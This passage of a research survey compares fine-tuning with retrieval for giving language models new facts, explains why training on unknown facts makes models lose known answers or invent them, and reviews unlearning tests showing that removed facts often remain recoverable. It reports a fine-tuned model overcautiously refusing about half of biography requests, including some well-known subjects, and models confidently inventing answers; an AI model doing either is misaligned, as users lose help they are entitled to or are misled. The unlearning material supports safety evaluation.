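Here $c$ is the passage, $q$ the question and $a_{<i}$ the answer so far, while $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\theta'}$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the next token. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two agree. In the sentence "Benedict is in Hubbard County", the teacher and student both predict "is in" after "Benedict", so training changes little there. The teacher then gives "Hubbard" a high probability because it has the passage in its context. The student doesn't, so training mostly changes its prediction of the fact itself. If the student matched the teacher on every question, it would answer as though it always had the right passage in its context.

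Kujanpää and colleagues compared fine-tuning with retrieval on Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, using 1,000 questions for each source. On average, Llama 3 8B scored 80.7% after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, 88.4% after self-distillation and 89.2% with retrieval. Self-distillation reached 90.5% when the training data included more questions, along with general instructions to protect older abilities. Combining retrieval with the standard version of self-distillation gave 90.0%. On the multi-step questions of HotpotQA, retrieval was hard to match, but adding self-distillation improved its results.

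Qwen2.5-14B already answered 62% of the Wikipedia questions without help, so the Amazon reviews are a better test of learning new facts. On questions about the reviews, it scored 16.5% without help, 85.5% after self-distillation and 87.1% with retrieval. The amount of training also differs greatly from that in Ovadia and colleagues' experiment. The model wrote 30 training questions for every test question, or roughly 150 for each document.

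Abonizio and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with much less text. They compared retrieval with continued pre-training on up to 40 machine-written variations of each news article. Llama 2 wrote its answers freely, so the multiple-choice format could not influence the results. With four kinds of rewriting, the fine-tuned model scored close to what retrieval of whole articles achieved, which was just below the score when the correct article was supplied. However, one of the four kinds consisted of questions and answers, and GPT-4o had written both these and the test questions. When the researchers left out the question-and-answer rewrites, fine-tuning only approached the weaker form of retrieval, which used short chunks of articles.

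Han and colleagues outperformed retrieval by increasing the amount of training text. They combined question-answer pairs, each with a short explanation, and documents that a larger model had rewritten in many ways. The retrieval system they compared against was fairly strong, using a reranker to pick the best eight of 128 candidate passages.

| Test | Model | Fine-tuned | Retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
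| QuALITY (articles and stories) | Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2% | 65.3% | 69.7% |
| QuALITY | Qwen3 8B | 70.1% | 69.2% | 73.6% |
| LongHealth (medical records) | Llama 3.1 8B | 71.2% | 70.0% | 80.3% |
| LongHealth | Qwen3 8B | 76.7% | 73.7% | 82.3% |
| FinanceBench (company filings) | Llama 3.1 8B | 52.6% | 48.0% | 54.3% |
| FinanceBench | Qwen3 8B | 55.5% | 58.8% | 60.2% |

Fine-tuning beat retrieval in five of the six cases, but mostly by small margins. FinanceBench has only 150 questions, so the differences on it amount to a handful of answers. The models tested with retrieval also didn't get the extra training, so they missed the extra practice it gave in answering questions with an explanation. The experiment with medical questions showed that such practice helps by itself, so it may account for part of fine-tuning's lead.

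Combining fine-tuning with retrieval gave the more convincing result, beating retrieval alone in every case, by 5.9 points on average. Ovadia and colleagues found the opposite for news. Han and colleagues mixed general web text into the training to limit forgetting, which may explain part of the difference. When the methods are combined, the fine-tuned model can fill in what the search misses, while the retrieved passages help it recall details or supply ones it never learned.

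Their method needs a lot of text. For QuALITY, they trained on up to 700 million tokens, around 400 times the length of the originals. In a comparison of model sizes, they estimated that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model would need 102 times the original text to match retrieval, and a 1.7-billion-parameter one 813 times. Both figures are extrapolations, because the training runs stopped at 88 million tokens, about 50 times the original text. Still, larger models seem to learn new facts from less text. If so, the early results with 7-billion-parameter models are a poor guide to what much larger models can learn.

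### When the search goes wrong

Every retrieval score depends on the search system used. A model may fail to answer because it received the wrong passage, and a better search system would change the comparison with fine-tuning even if the model and its training stayed the same.

In *RING*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2026) found that retrieval's lead over fine-tuning depended on the quality of the search. They collected 170,000 Chinese news documents from June and July 2025, translated them into English, and tested Qwen3 models whose pre-training predates the news. Without help, the 8-billion-weight model answered 6.8% of the English questions correctly. Training all its weights on the documents raised this to 26.9%. With retrieval, it scored between 28.6% for the weakest single-passage search and 39.5% for the best search with a reranker, a lead over fine-tuning of about 2 to 13 points. With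 a 14-billion-weight model, plain fine-tuning scored 28.8%, better than the weakest search (26.5%) but worse than the best (38.3%).

More passages did not always help; five gave 37.2% and ten gave 36.9%. In Abonizio and colleagues' experiment, the model did much worse with five 512-token chunks than with one whole article. Splitting an article can separate an answer from the sentence that identifies whom it concerns.

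Retrieval can also lower accuracy when the question has nothing to do with the documents. Abonizio and colleagues placed retrieved news before the questions in seven unrelated question sets, and accuracy fell more than it did after most kinds of fine-tuning. This test seems somewhat unfair, because a practical system could skip the search or discard poor matches. Still, it shows that an irrelevant passage can cause a model to miss a question it would otherwise have answered correctly.

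Fine-tuning has practical advantages that accuracy scores don't measure, such as speed. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the fully fine-tuned model began its answer after 0.4 seconds, compared with 4 seconds for the best retrieval system. But retrieval is easier to keep current, since adding a document to the index requires no training.

### What a correct answer with a passage can show

Suppose a model answers a question wrongly on its own but correctly when given the right passage. The model can evidently read the passage and do the reasoning the question requires, so it failed the first time because it lacked access to the fact. This comparison helps evaluators interpret a low score without documents, which could otherwise mean that the model lacks either the knowledge or the skill.

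How much skill the result demonstrates depends on the question. If the passage says that Benedict is in Hubbard County, the model only has to find and copy the name. The questions from Yang, Song and colleagues require more, but each comes from one 200-token chunk, so a single passage will often contain every fact needed. A model could pass that test and still fail to connect facts from separate documents.

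The result also leaves open whether the fact was already in the weights. News from after the cutoff can't have been, so when passages raised Orca 2's score on the 2023 events from 45.6% to 87.6%, they must have supplied facts the model did not have. For older facts, a passage might supply the fact or help the model recall one it had stored but failed to retrieve. Calderon and colleagues' test for encoding also uses a passage to help the model recall a fact, but that passage stops before the answer. A retrieved passage normally includes the answer, so the model can succeed whether or not it had stored the fact.

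Retrieval helps even with material that a model has already trained on. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 30 million to 3 billion weights from scratch to control exactly which documents each one had seen. They compared retrieval from new documents with retrieval from the model's own pre-training data. For models with at least 728 million weights, the old documents gave 72–92% of the benefit of the new ones, measured by the probability the model assigned to the right answer.

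A small model can process a document in pre-training and retain little of it, so the finding doesn't show that the weights held those facts all along. The passages may have helped the model recall facts it had retained weakly, or supplied facts it had lost. In either case, the benefit of a passage can't be used to measure how much of its content was new to the model.

The same distinction between storage and recall affects the scores for fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues went beyond plain fine-tuning with a method that teaches a model to search its own weights. They first trained one part of the model on the news documents. They then froze those weights and used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to write out a relevant fragment from memory before answering. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward the model for recalling the right fragment and answering correctly. This last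 step raised accuracy on the English questions from 28.4% to 35.1%, about the same as a plain search with an external index.

The documents behind the test questions did not appear in the last two stages, so the facts must have entered the weights in the first. Accuracy rose from about 20% to over 32% with reinforcement learning among documents the model had memorised well. Accuracy fell sharply for documents memorised poorly, which suggests that the model was recalling the news and not just guessing better. The first stage conferred the facts, and the later training revealed some that the model had been unable to use. A fine-tuned model that scores poorly against retrieval may therefore have stored more facts during fine-tuning than its score suggests.

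## Why training on unknown facts makes a model get known facts wrong

Training on unfamiliar facts can make a model lose an answer it used to give, such as Ernest Holmes as the founder of Science of Mind. The model may also invent an answer it never had, such as the county of an unfamiliar village, instead of responding "I don't know". Schulman and Goldberg were mainly worried about invented answers. Most later experiments counted lost answers, which are easier to detect because the model was right before fine-tuning and wrong afterwards.

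Gekhman and colleagues define hallucination as the loss of an answer the model already knew, and measure it by accuracy on held-out questions. Accuracy would not show a rise in invented answers, because if the model never knew where Benedict is, "Texas" and "I don't know" both count as wrong.

### How much PaLM 2-S lost

After every epoch, on every mix of Known and Unknown facts, Gekhman and colleagues recorded PaLM 2-S's test accuracy and fitted a straight-line formula to the results. It relates accuracy, in per cent, to the numbers of Known and Unknown training examples that the model has fitted so far ($N_{\text{Kn}}$ and $N_{\text{Unk}}$), as shares of the whole data set $|D|$:

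$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{Kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{Unk}}}{|D|}$$

For a data set that is half Known and half Unknown, the formula predicts that accuracy rises from 36.9% to about 40.6% as the model fits the Known half, then falls to 36.4% as it fits the Unknown half. Measured accuracy fell from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% after 50 epochs. The predicted fall of just over 4 points is therefore about right, though both predicted accuracies are more than 2 points too low. The formula is less accurate for a data set of Unknown facts alone, where it predicts a fall of 8.3 points and the actual fall was 11.7.

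A model fits more Unknown facts the longer it trains, so we can't tell from the formula alone whether the Unknown facts or the longer training made it get known facts wrong. We can separate the two using the runs in which Gekhman and colleagues trained the model on one class of facts at a time, always with 6,142 questions.

| Facts in the training data | All test questions, early stopping | All test questions, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown questions, early stopping | HighlyKnown questions, 50 epochs |
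|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

Fifty epochs of training on Unknown facts made the model get wrong about four in ten of the questions it had previously answered most reliably, while the same amount of training on HighlyKnown or MaybeKnown facts did almost no harm.

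Over the same 50 epochs on Unknown facts, accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions rose from 6.5% to 12.2%. For a WeaklyKnown fact, the model ranks a wrong answer first and the right answer somewhere below it. Training that shuffled the rankings more or less at random would move some right answers out of first place and others into it, so it could produce both changes.

Developers can avoid most of the harm by stopping early or by leaving out the Unknown examples. When Gekhman and colleagues filtered these examples from the mixed data sets, the model kept nearly all of its accuracy through 50 epochs. They report that Meta applied a similar principle to Llama 3 by keeping its fine-tuning examples in line with what the models knew from pre-training. But a data set that covers many tasks may have no single best stopping point, and filtering requires first sampling the model's answers to every question.

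### Three explanations for the lost answers

Kaplan and colleagues compare three explanations and ask what each one predicts.

Schulman and Goldberg conjecture that training on unknown answers teaches a model to make answers up. Learned guessing extends this conjecture to questions the model could have answered properly. If this is right, the damage should depend on how many unsupported answers the model trains on, not on the names of the people or places in them.

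Because the weights can hold only so many facts, new facts replace old ones. The damage should grow with the number of new facts and affect old facts of every kind.

Interference occurs when changing the weights to record one fact also disturbs facts about similar subjects, because the model stores them in overlapping ways. It should mainly damage facts about subjects that resemble the new ones. New facts about subjects unlike anything the model knows should do little harm, however many there are.

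### A million invented places

To test these predictions, Kaplan and colleagues invented places with either realistic names, such as Bergadena, or random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on between a thousand and a million of these places, each paired with a country, and then tested it on real places whose countries it had known before this training.

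With a million realistic names, accuracy on the real places fell 39 points from its peak. With code names it fell by 0 to 4 points at every size, although the model had fitted all the new facts in both cases. Kaplan and colleagues also replaced the real countries used as answers with invented countries or codes. A million realistic names still lowered accuracy by 38 to 41 points, and a million code names by about 4, so the loss depended on the kind of place name and hardly at all on the kind of answer.

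They then made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each realistic name with pieces of code. Before fine-tuning, they measured how closely the model's hidden states for each kind of name matched its states for real cities, using the cosine of the angle between them (1 means the same direction). Then they trained the model on 10,000 places of each kind.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
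|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Limited capacity was never a very likely explanation at this scale, and these results are strong evidence against it. Specifying one of about 200 countries takes fewer than 8 bits, so a million answers take fewer than 8 million bits, in a model with 1.5 billion weights. The fine-tuning set for PaLM 2-S contained only a few thousand facts.

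They are weaker evidence against learned guessing. Kaplan and colleagues assume that a guessing habit would not depend on what the names look like. But a model can easily distinguish Loc_fcfb46ee from Milan, so it might learn to guess about codes and still answer normally about cities. A habit learned from a name like Bergadena would be more likely to spread to Milan, and the likelihood would rise with the resemblance, which is the pattern in the table. The bigger problem for learned guessing is that the model knew the answers to the test questions. A habit of guessing when it doesn't know the answer shouldn't make it miss answers it knows, unless it also stops retrieving them.

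### How similar names could interfere

Kaplan and colleagues explain the losses with an associative memory, a simple mathematical model in which the subject of a question serves as the key to its answer. Each subject $x$ has a key $k_x$, the hidden state that represents it, and each possible answer $y$ has a direction $u_y$. The memory is a single matrix $W$, which adds up one term for every stored fact, and the score $s_y(x)$ measures how strongly the memory favours answer $y$ for subject $x$:

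$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\,k_x^{\top}, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^{\top}\,W\,k_x$$

Here $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$, and the model gives whichever answer has the highest score. In practice, the keys of different subjects overlap, so each stored fact slightly affects what the model retrieves for the others. If the keys were all at right angles, each would retrieve only its own answer.

A small training step on a new fact, with subject $x_j$ and answer $a_j$, adds another term to the matrix. For an old subject $x_h$, this changes the score of answer $y$ by

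$$\delta_y(x_h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j}-\bar u_j\rangle \cdot \langle k_{x_j},\, k_{x_h}\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\bar u_j$ is the average answer direction weighted by the model's current probabilities, and the angle brackets denote a dot product. The first product is how hard the step pushes towards or away from $y$. The second is the overlap between the two keys, which determines how much of the push reaches the old fact.

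Suppose a model scores Italy 5 points above Greece for Milan. It then learns that Bergadena is in Greece, which raises Greece by 10 points relative to Italy for Bergadena. If the two cities' keys have length 1 and an overlap of 0.7, Greece also gains 7 points on Italy for Milan and overtakes it. With an overlap of 0.1, Greece gains only 1 point, and the model still answers "Italy".

When there are many new facts, their pushes go in different directions and partly cancel, which leaves a random disturbance. Kaplan and colleagues estimate the chance of losing the old fact as

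$$\Pr[\text{lose } x_h] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right), \qquad S_h = \sum_j \langle k_{x_j},\, k_{x_h}\rangle^2$$

where $m_h$ is the lead of the right answer over its closest rival before fine-tuning, $d$ is the number of dimensions in a key, and $g$ is a decreasing function. A loss becomes likelier with more new facts, with more overlap, and with a smaller lead at the start.

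The evidence on the size of the lead is mixed. In the small Qwen model, accuracy fell by about 21 points on MaybeKnown facts and about 13 on HighlyKnown facts, as we would expect from the formula. But when PaLM 2-S was trained only on Unknown facts, its accuracy fell by about 16 points on MaybeKnown facts and about 40 on HighlyKnown facts.

If we use the measured similarities as the overlaps, the formula also wrongly predicts that the million code names do more damage than ten thousand realistic names. At an average overlap of 0.45, the code names give an $S_h$ of at least 200,000, while the realistic names can't give more than 10,000, even if every overlap were 1. But the loss was at most 4 points with the code names and about 10 with the realistic names. Kaplan and colleagues say that their account predicts only which conditions do more harm, and here it gets that wrong. Perhaps much of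 the measured similarity comes from features that aren't used to look up facts.

The derivation also treats the keys as fixed, although Kaplan and colleagues found that they move. The model's hidden states for real places shifted by about 5% as it learned the format. They moved no further when it trained on code names, but the shift grew to about 11% when it trained on realistic names. This drift supports the general idea of interference, and the table of name types is strong evidence for that idea. The formula is best read as a sketch of how interference might work.

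### Holding the model to its earlier answers

If new facts disturb the ranking of answers to old questions, a penalty for changing that ranking should help. Kaplan and colleagues tried this with a form of self-distillation. Kujanpää and colleagues had used the same term for teaching a model to answer as if it had a passage in its prompt, but Kaplan's method involves no passage. The model first trains on Known facts for one epoch to learn the format, and a frozen copy of it becomes the teacher. The model then trains on Known and Unknown facts together, with a penalty whenever its output probabilities differ from the teacher's. The penalty is computed only on the training questions, not on the held-out facts.

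Standard fine-tuning lowered the small Qwen model's accuracy on held-out Known facts by about 15 points, and self-distillation reduced the drop to about 2. The model still fitted 93.4% of the Unknown facts, compared with 94.6% without the self-distillation penalty. In the two larger models, standard fine-tuning left accuracy 11 to 12 points below that of a model trained on Known facts alone, and self-distillation reduced the gap to 2 or 3.

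Limiting changes to the weights worked much less well than self-distillation. The small model finished with 90.8% accuracy on the held-out facts under self-distillation and 78.0% under standard fine-tuning. None of the weight-based methods, which included LoRA, exceeded 83.4% even at their best settings. The choice of outputs to protect also mattered. In a run with 10,000 invented places, a penalty on only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position reduced the drop in accuracy from about 10 points to 3, while a penalty on 76 random tokens gave no protection. The most probable tokens are likely to include the rival answers, such as other countries.

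This fits the interference account well, but the same penalty would also restrain a guessing habit. The teacher has trained only on Known facts, so it should be unsure about many of the Unknown ones, and a model that has to stay close to it can't become fully confident in answers it has no basis for.

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the comparison on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses where facts appear only incidentally. They tested the model on 229 facts it had known before fine-tuning. Accuracy under standard fine-tuning peaked at 86.9% and ended at 79.5%, while self-distillation ended at 85.2%. That drop is about 17 questions, and the final score under standard fine-tuning is only about 6 questions below the model's score before fine-tuning. Self-distillation did better, as in the controlled experiments, but the size of its benefit is uncertain.

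### What learned guessing explains

According to Gekhman and colleagues, *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that when a model is asked about something outside its knowledge, it mimics the responses paired with the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. If those responses are all confident, the model should answer other unfamiliar questions confidently too, and if they admit ignorance, it should learn to do the same.

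Gekhman and colleagues tried the second option by replacing every Unknown answer in the half-and-half data set with "I don't know". At early stopping, PaLM 2-S answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. After 50 epochs, it answered 55.6% with the same accuracy.

Some of this improvement came from the model declining questions it could have answered. At early stopping, it correctly answered about 36% of all test questions (the product of the two percentages), compared with 43% when it trained on the real answers. It declined 41% of the questions, although only a third of the test set was Unknown. However, its share of correct answers fell by only about 2 points by the end of training, compared with 4 points for the model trained on the real answers.

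This result shows that a model's tendency to invent answers depends on how unknown questions are labelled in the fine-tuning data. It can't explain why models start getting known facts wrong, because relabelling removes both the encouragement to guess and the new facts that could interfere with old ones.

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) suggest one way that guessing could stop a model from giving answers it knows. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a degree subject, and taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about 2,000 of them through continued pre-training. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of those 2,000 people and tested it on the other half. In some runs, all the fine-tuning questions about one attribute, such as the degree subject, were about the 1,000 people the model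 had not been taught about. Accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half. It also fell, though less, on the other attributes and on real questions from EntityQuestions.

Dang and colleagues found that the number of unfamiliar facts mattered less than whether the model also trained on familiar facts about the same attribute. Accuracy declined gradually at first when they replaced some of the questions about an attribute with unfamiliar ones and kept the rest. It fell much faster when they dropped the familiar questions and used the same number of unfamiliar ones, even when there were few of them.

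They also measured how much weight the model's attention layers gave the person's name just before the answer. The weight was lower in models trained on unfamiliar people, and it fell further as accuracy fell. Learned guessing would produce this pattern, because a model that can't use the names in the training questions to predict degree subjects can still reduce its loss by ignoring the names and giving common subjects. It may then also ignore the names of people it has already learned about.

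To test whether reduced attention to the name causes these errors, Dang and colleagues added a strong penalty for changing the outputs of the attention layers. The model then lost fewer correct answers, both about the affected attribute and on the real questions. But on the real questions, the attention weight on names dropped further than it had without the penalty, so reduced attention to the name can't be the whole explanation.

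Zucchet and colleagues found no such change in attention when they fine-tuned a small model on biographies of new people, yet its performance on the people it already knew collapsed within a few hundred steps. They could reproduce the main effects in a simple network with no attention layers, which suggests that the stored facts interfere with one another. The results may disagree because the experiments trained the models on different tasks. The small model was still trained on biographies and could retrieve facts as before. Dang and colleagues' model had to learn to answer questions during fine-tuning, and they compared its attention with that of a model that had learned to do so from facts about familiar people.

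The small model's accuracy on old facts collapsed before it had learned much about the new people, so training on new facts can apparently damage old ones before the model learns the new ones. PaLM 2-S retained old facts for longer. Even when trained on Unknown facts alone, it still answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown questions correctly at early stopping.

### Damage to other types of question

Gekhman and colleagues also tested PaLM 2-S on seven relations that were absent from its fine-tuning data, such as who founded, owned or wrote something. Unknown examples also reduced accuracy on these relations, by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the trained ones. In the equivalent linear formula, accuracy rises by 3.2 points times the share of training examples that are Known and fitted, and falls by 3.0 points times the share that are Unknown and fitted. The researchers conclude that the model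 had probably learned a general behaviour of giving answers that are not grounded in what it knows.

That is a reasonable case for learned guessing, because training on where places are doesn't obviously overlap with knowing who founded a movement. But the relations were not completely separate. Some training questions were about the country where a work was created, and some test questions were about who wrote or performed a work, so similar titles could have interfered with each other.

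Training on unknown facts may also cause errors on known facts when the questions about them are worded similarly. Dang and colleagues trained their model to reason about unfamiliar people and tested it on variants of the same task. Performance fell by 17 to 19% on variants with similar wording and by 6 to 7% on variants with different wording. Whether the variant had the same meaning made little difference. The questions put to PaLM 2-S were all short and followed fixed patterns, so they shared much of their wording, and errors could have spread between them in this way.

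### Different explanations for different errors

Learned guessing and interference conflict less than they appear to, because the main experiments behind them measure different errors. Kaplan and colleagues counted correct answers that the model lost. They did not measure whether learning a million code names makes a model more likely to name a country for an unfamiliar place. Kang and colleagues examined unfamiliar questions, for which the model had no correct answer to lose.

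Interference better explains why a model stops placing Milan in Italy, while learned guessing better explains why it names a county for an unknown village. The two explanations overlap somewhat, since Dang and colleagues' results suggest that a model that learns to disregard names will also lose correct answers.

Invented answers can also arise before fine-tuning. Zucchet and colleagues looked for them during the first stage of their small model's training. If four companies employ equal numbers of people, a model that knows nothing about a person should give each company a probability of 25%, for an average loss of 2 bits. If it instead gives 97% to a company picked at random and 1% to each of the others, its average loss is about 5 bits. A loss above 2 bits is therefore a sign of unjustified confidence.

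As soon as the small model started learning facts about the people in its training data, it began to make overconfident predictions about people who weren't in that data. It was still less confident about them than about the people it had been trained on. Fine-tuning a model to say "I don't know" can build on this kind of difference.

### Whether the lost answers are still stored

When a fine-tuned model gets a known fact wrong, fine-tuning may have erased the fact from its weights, or the fact may still be there but the model can no longer recall it. Gekhman and colleagues left this question open and counted both cases as hallucinations. Kaplan and colleagues also allow that interference may damage recall without erasing the knowledge.

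Another experiment by Dang and colleagues suggests that the model still holds many of the answers it stops giving. They trained the model on unfamiliar facts, then on a small batch of familiar ones, a method they call KnownPatch. When the familiar examples made up 20% of the data, accuracy on the invented people came close to that of a model trained only on familiar facts, and accuracy on the real questions was slightly higher. Mixing the same examples evenly throughout training helped much less.

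The final batch did not contain the answers to the test questions, and it helped even with types of fact it didn't cover. If the earlier training had erased the answers, a batch of other facts could not have brought them back. The recovery resembles the one in Hinton and Plaut's network, where retraining on some of the old associations restored the rest.

Zucchet and colleagues tried something similar by mixing descriptions of the original people into the training on new ones. This reduced the final loss but did not prevent the early collapse. Because the model saw the old facts again, the result is weaker evidence about whether they had survived. A more direct check would be to apply the encoding test from Calderon and colleagues to the answers a fine-tuned model has lost. In that test, the model continues a passage that stops just before the answer.

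### Removing unknown claims from longer texts

Most fine-tuning data consist of longer responses, which may combine facts that the model knows with others that it doesn't. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, compared ways of bringing such responses into line with a model's knowledge. Their own main method, Recall Rewrite, processes each response as follows:

1. A second, more capable language model splits the response into separate claims and writes five questions about each factual one.
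2. The model that is to be fine-tuned answers every question twice.
3. A claim counts as known if at least two of its questions receive a supporting answer and no more than two receive a contradicting one.
4. The second model rewrites the response without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on 3,468 conversations prepared in different ways, asked each resulting model for short biographies of 500 people, and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The numbers of unsupported claims below are estimates calculated from their other figures.

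| Responses used for training | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
| The model's own responses (FLAME) | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 34.0% |
| The model's own responses, checked and rewritten (Evidence Rewrite) | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 42.3% |
| Originals without low-probability claims (UNIT) | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% |
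| Originals without claims the model can't recall (Recall Rewrite) | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite eliminated more than three-quarters of the unsupported claims, but it also halved the number of supported ones and made the model refuse half of the requests. According to Becker and colleagues, almost all the refusals concerned people about whom the standard model had made things up. On a second test, with a wider range of subjects, the model sometimes refused to discuss well-known ones. The researchers caution against reading Recall Rewrite's results as better recall, because much of the improvement comes from the model being more conservative about when to answer. A common summary score obscures this because it counts every refusal as fully correct. On that score, Recall Rewrite rises from 34.1% to 76.4%.

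An earlier method, UNIT, removes claims from the training data if the model gives them a low probability. It provides cleaner evidence that training on unknown claims encourages a model to make things up. The UNIT model almost never refused, and it made nearly the same number of supported claims as the standard model but about a third fewer unsupported ones.

FLAME had no such benefit, although it was also meant to keep the training responses within the model's knowledge. It trains the model on its own responses to factual prompts, and those responses already contain invented claims. Evidence Rewrite, which checks the responses against Wikipedia and rewrites them, removed almost half of the unsupported claims but also more than a quarter of the supported ones.

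## Testing on facts that were not trained on

After 50 epochs of fine-tuning, PaLM 2-S answered every question in its training data correctly, whatever the fact's original class. A correct answer to one of those questions therefore can't show whether the model learned the fact in pretraining or in fine-tuning. The model would have learned made-up answers too, just as the small Qwen model learned to place Loc_fcfb46ee in a real country.

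Fine-tuning a model on false answers affects how it answers questions outside the training data. *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024) compares LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on true answers with a copy fine-tuned on answers that the researchers had shuffled among questions of the same type. The model trained on true answers got about 29% of the test questions right, and the copy got about 11%. Given enough epochs, both would probably score near 100% on their own training data, so only the test scores can distinguish them.

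Answers about held-out facts are also better evidence of what a model knew before fine-tuning. Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes a model on Benedict's county and thousands of other facts, then asks who founded Science of Mind. If the fine-tuning data neither contain the answer nor make it easier to guess, and the model replies "Ernest Holmes", the fact must have come from pre-training. Fine-tuning may have revealed it, or the model may have been able to answer all along. The evaluator can check by asking the question before fine-tuning too.

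If the evaluator assigned facts to training and testing at random, the two groups should be alike, so the share of held-out facts that the model answers is a fair estimate of the share of training facts it could have answered without being taught them. This estimate doesn't settle whether the weights already held Benedict's county.

### Facts a model was supposed to forget

One of the most careful versions of this test comes from research on unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. A model that stops answering after unlearning may have lost the facts, or it may still store them and merely fail to give them. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to find out which:

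1. The evaluator takes a set of facts that the model knows and splits it at random into a training group, T, and a validation group, V.
2. The unlearning method is the thing under test, so the evaluator applies it to both groups. The model's accuracy on them falls.
3. The evaluator fine-tunes the model on the correct answers in T.
4. The evaluator tests the model on V.

Learning the facts in T does not help a model guess the facts in V. If fine-tuning on T restores accuracy on V, the weights must still have held the facts in V after unlearning, and the fine-tuning revealed them.

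Deeb and Roger define removal using mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949 (the answer is 1948). Let $Y$ be the correct answer, treated as something that could have turned out either way. Let $\theta$ be the weights after the original training and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The method has fully removed the fact if

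$$I(U(\theta);Y) = 0$$

In other words, if the organisation had been founded in 1949 and the pre-training text had given that date, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different. The definition applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess. Anyone with a rough idea of history knows that the organisation is not a million years old, so removing its founding date from the model wouldn't remove that knowledge.

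Nobody can rerun pre-training in a world with a different founding date, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on V as a rough guide to the mutual information. For a question with two equally likely answers, a standard result called Fano's inequality makes the connection exact. If some procedure gets the right answer out of the weights with probability $p$, then

$$I(U(\theta);Y) \;\ge\; 1 - h(p), \qquad h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

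With $p = 0.9$, the weights hold at least 0.53 bits of the 1-bit answer. With $p = 0.5$, the lower limit is zero, so the weights may hold nothing, or they may hold the whole fact in a form that the procedure didn't reach. High accuracy on V is therefore strong evidence that the facts survived, but low accuracy is much weaker evidence that they are gone.

One of the data sets, Years, consists of major twentieth-century events and their dates, which the model had learned in pre-training. Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B. The researchers divided the questions into five groups of 157, used four groups as T and one as V, and ran the test with two choices of V. They applied the unlearning methods to plain statements but fine-tuned and tested with multiple-choice questions, because a method should remove the fact however the question is worded.

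They tried three unlearning methods. All three lowered accuracy, though one did so much less than the others, and fine-tuning on T then brought accuracy on V back close to its original level. Deeb and Roger summarise this as a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on V of the unlearned model after fine-tuning on T}}{\text{accuracy on V of the original model after fine-tuning on T}}$$

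The original model gets the same fine-tuning, so practice with the question format affects both the numerator and the denominator of the recovery rate. In Years and two other data sets of facts from pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning had left the model's other abilities mostly intact, so the methods had hidden most of the facts without removing them.

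The recovery rate slightly overstates how much was recovered, because the questions have four options and a model that guesses will get about 25% right. If the original model scored 80%, a model that had lost every fact would still have a recovery rate of about 31%. Counting only accuracy above 25% would lower a rate of 88% to about 83% in this example, which hardly changes the conclusion.

### Birthdays that nobody could know

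Deeb and Roger's other relevant data set, Random Birthdays, pairs randomly generated names with random birth years. No model could have learned these pairings in pre-training, so they first taught them to the model by fine-tuning, then applied the unlearning methods and ran the same test. The recovery rate stayed high for one method but was below 35% for the other two. Guessing alone would give a rate of around 25% if the model had known nearly all the birthdays before unlearning, so those two methods seem to have left little for fine-tuning on T to recover.

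Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes to a model, which later training can easily reverse. If so, a conferred fact is less secure in the weights than a pre-trained one. But the two kinds of fact also differ in how varied their training text is. The date of a major event will have appeared in many different texts, while each birthday appeared only in one small data set. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with biographies showed how much a model's later recall of a fact depends on varied training text, so variety may explain the difference better than the stage of training does. Deeb and Roger tested only one data set of this kind and left the question open. They recommend testing unlearning methods on pre-trained facts, because fine-tuned ones can make a method look more thorough than it is.

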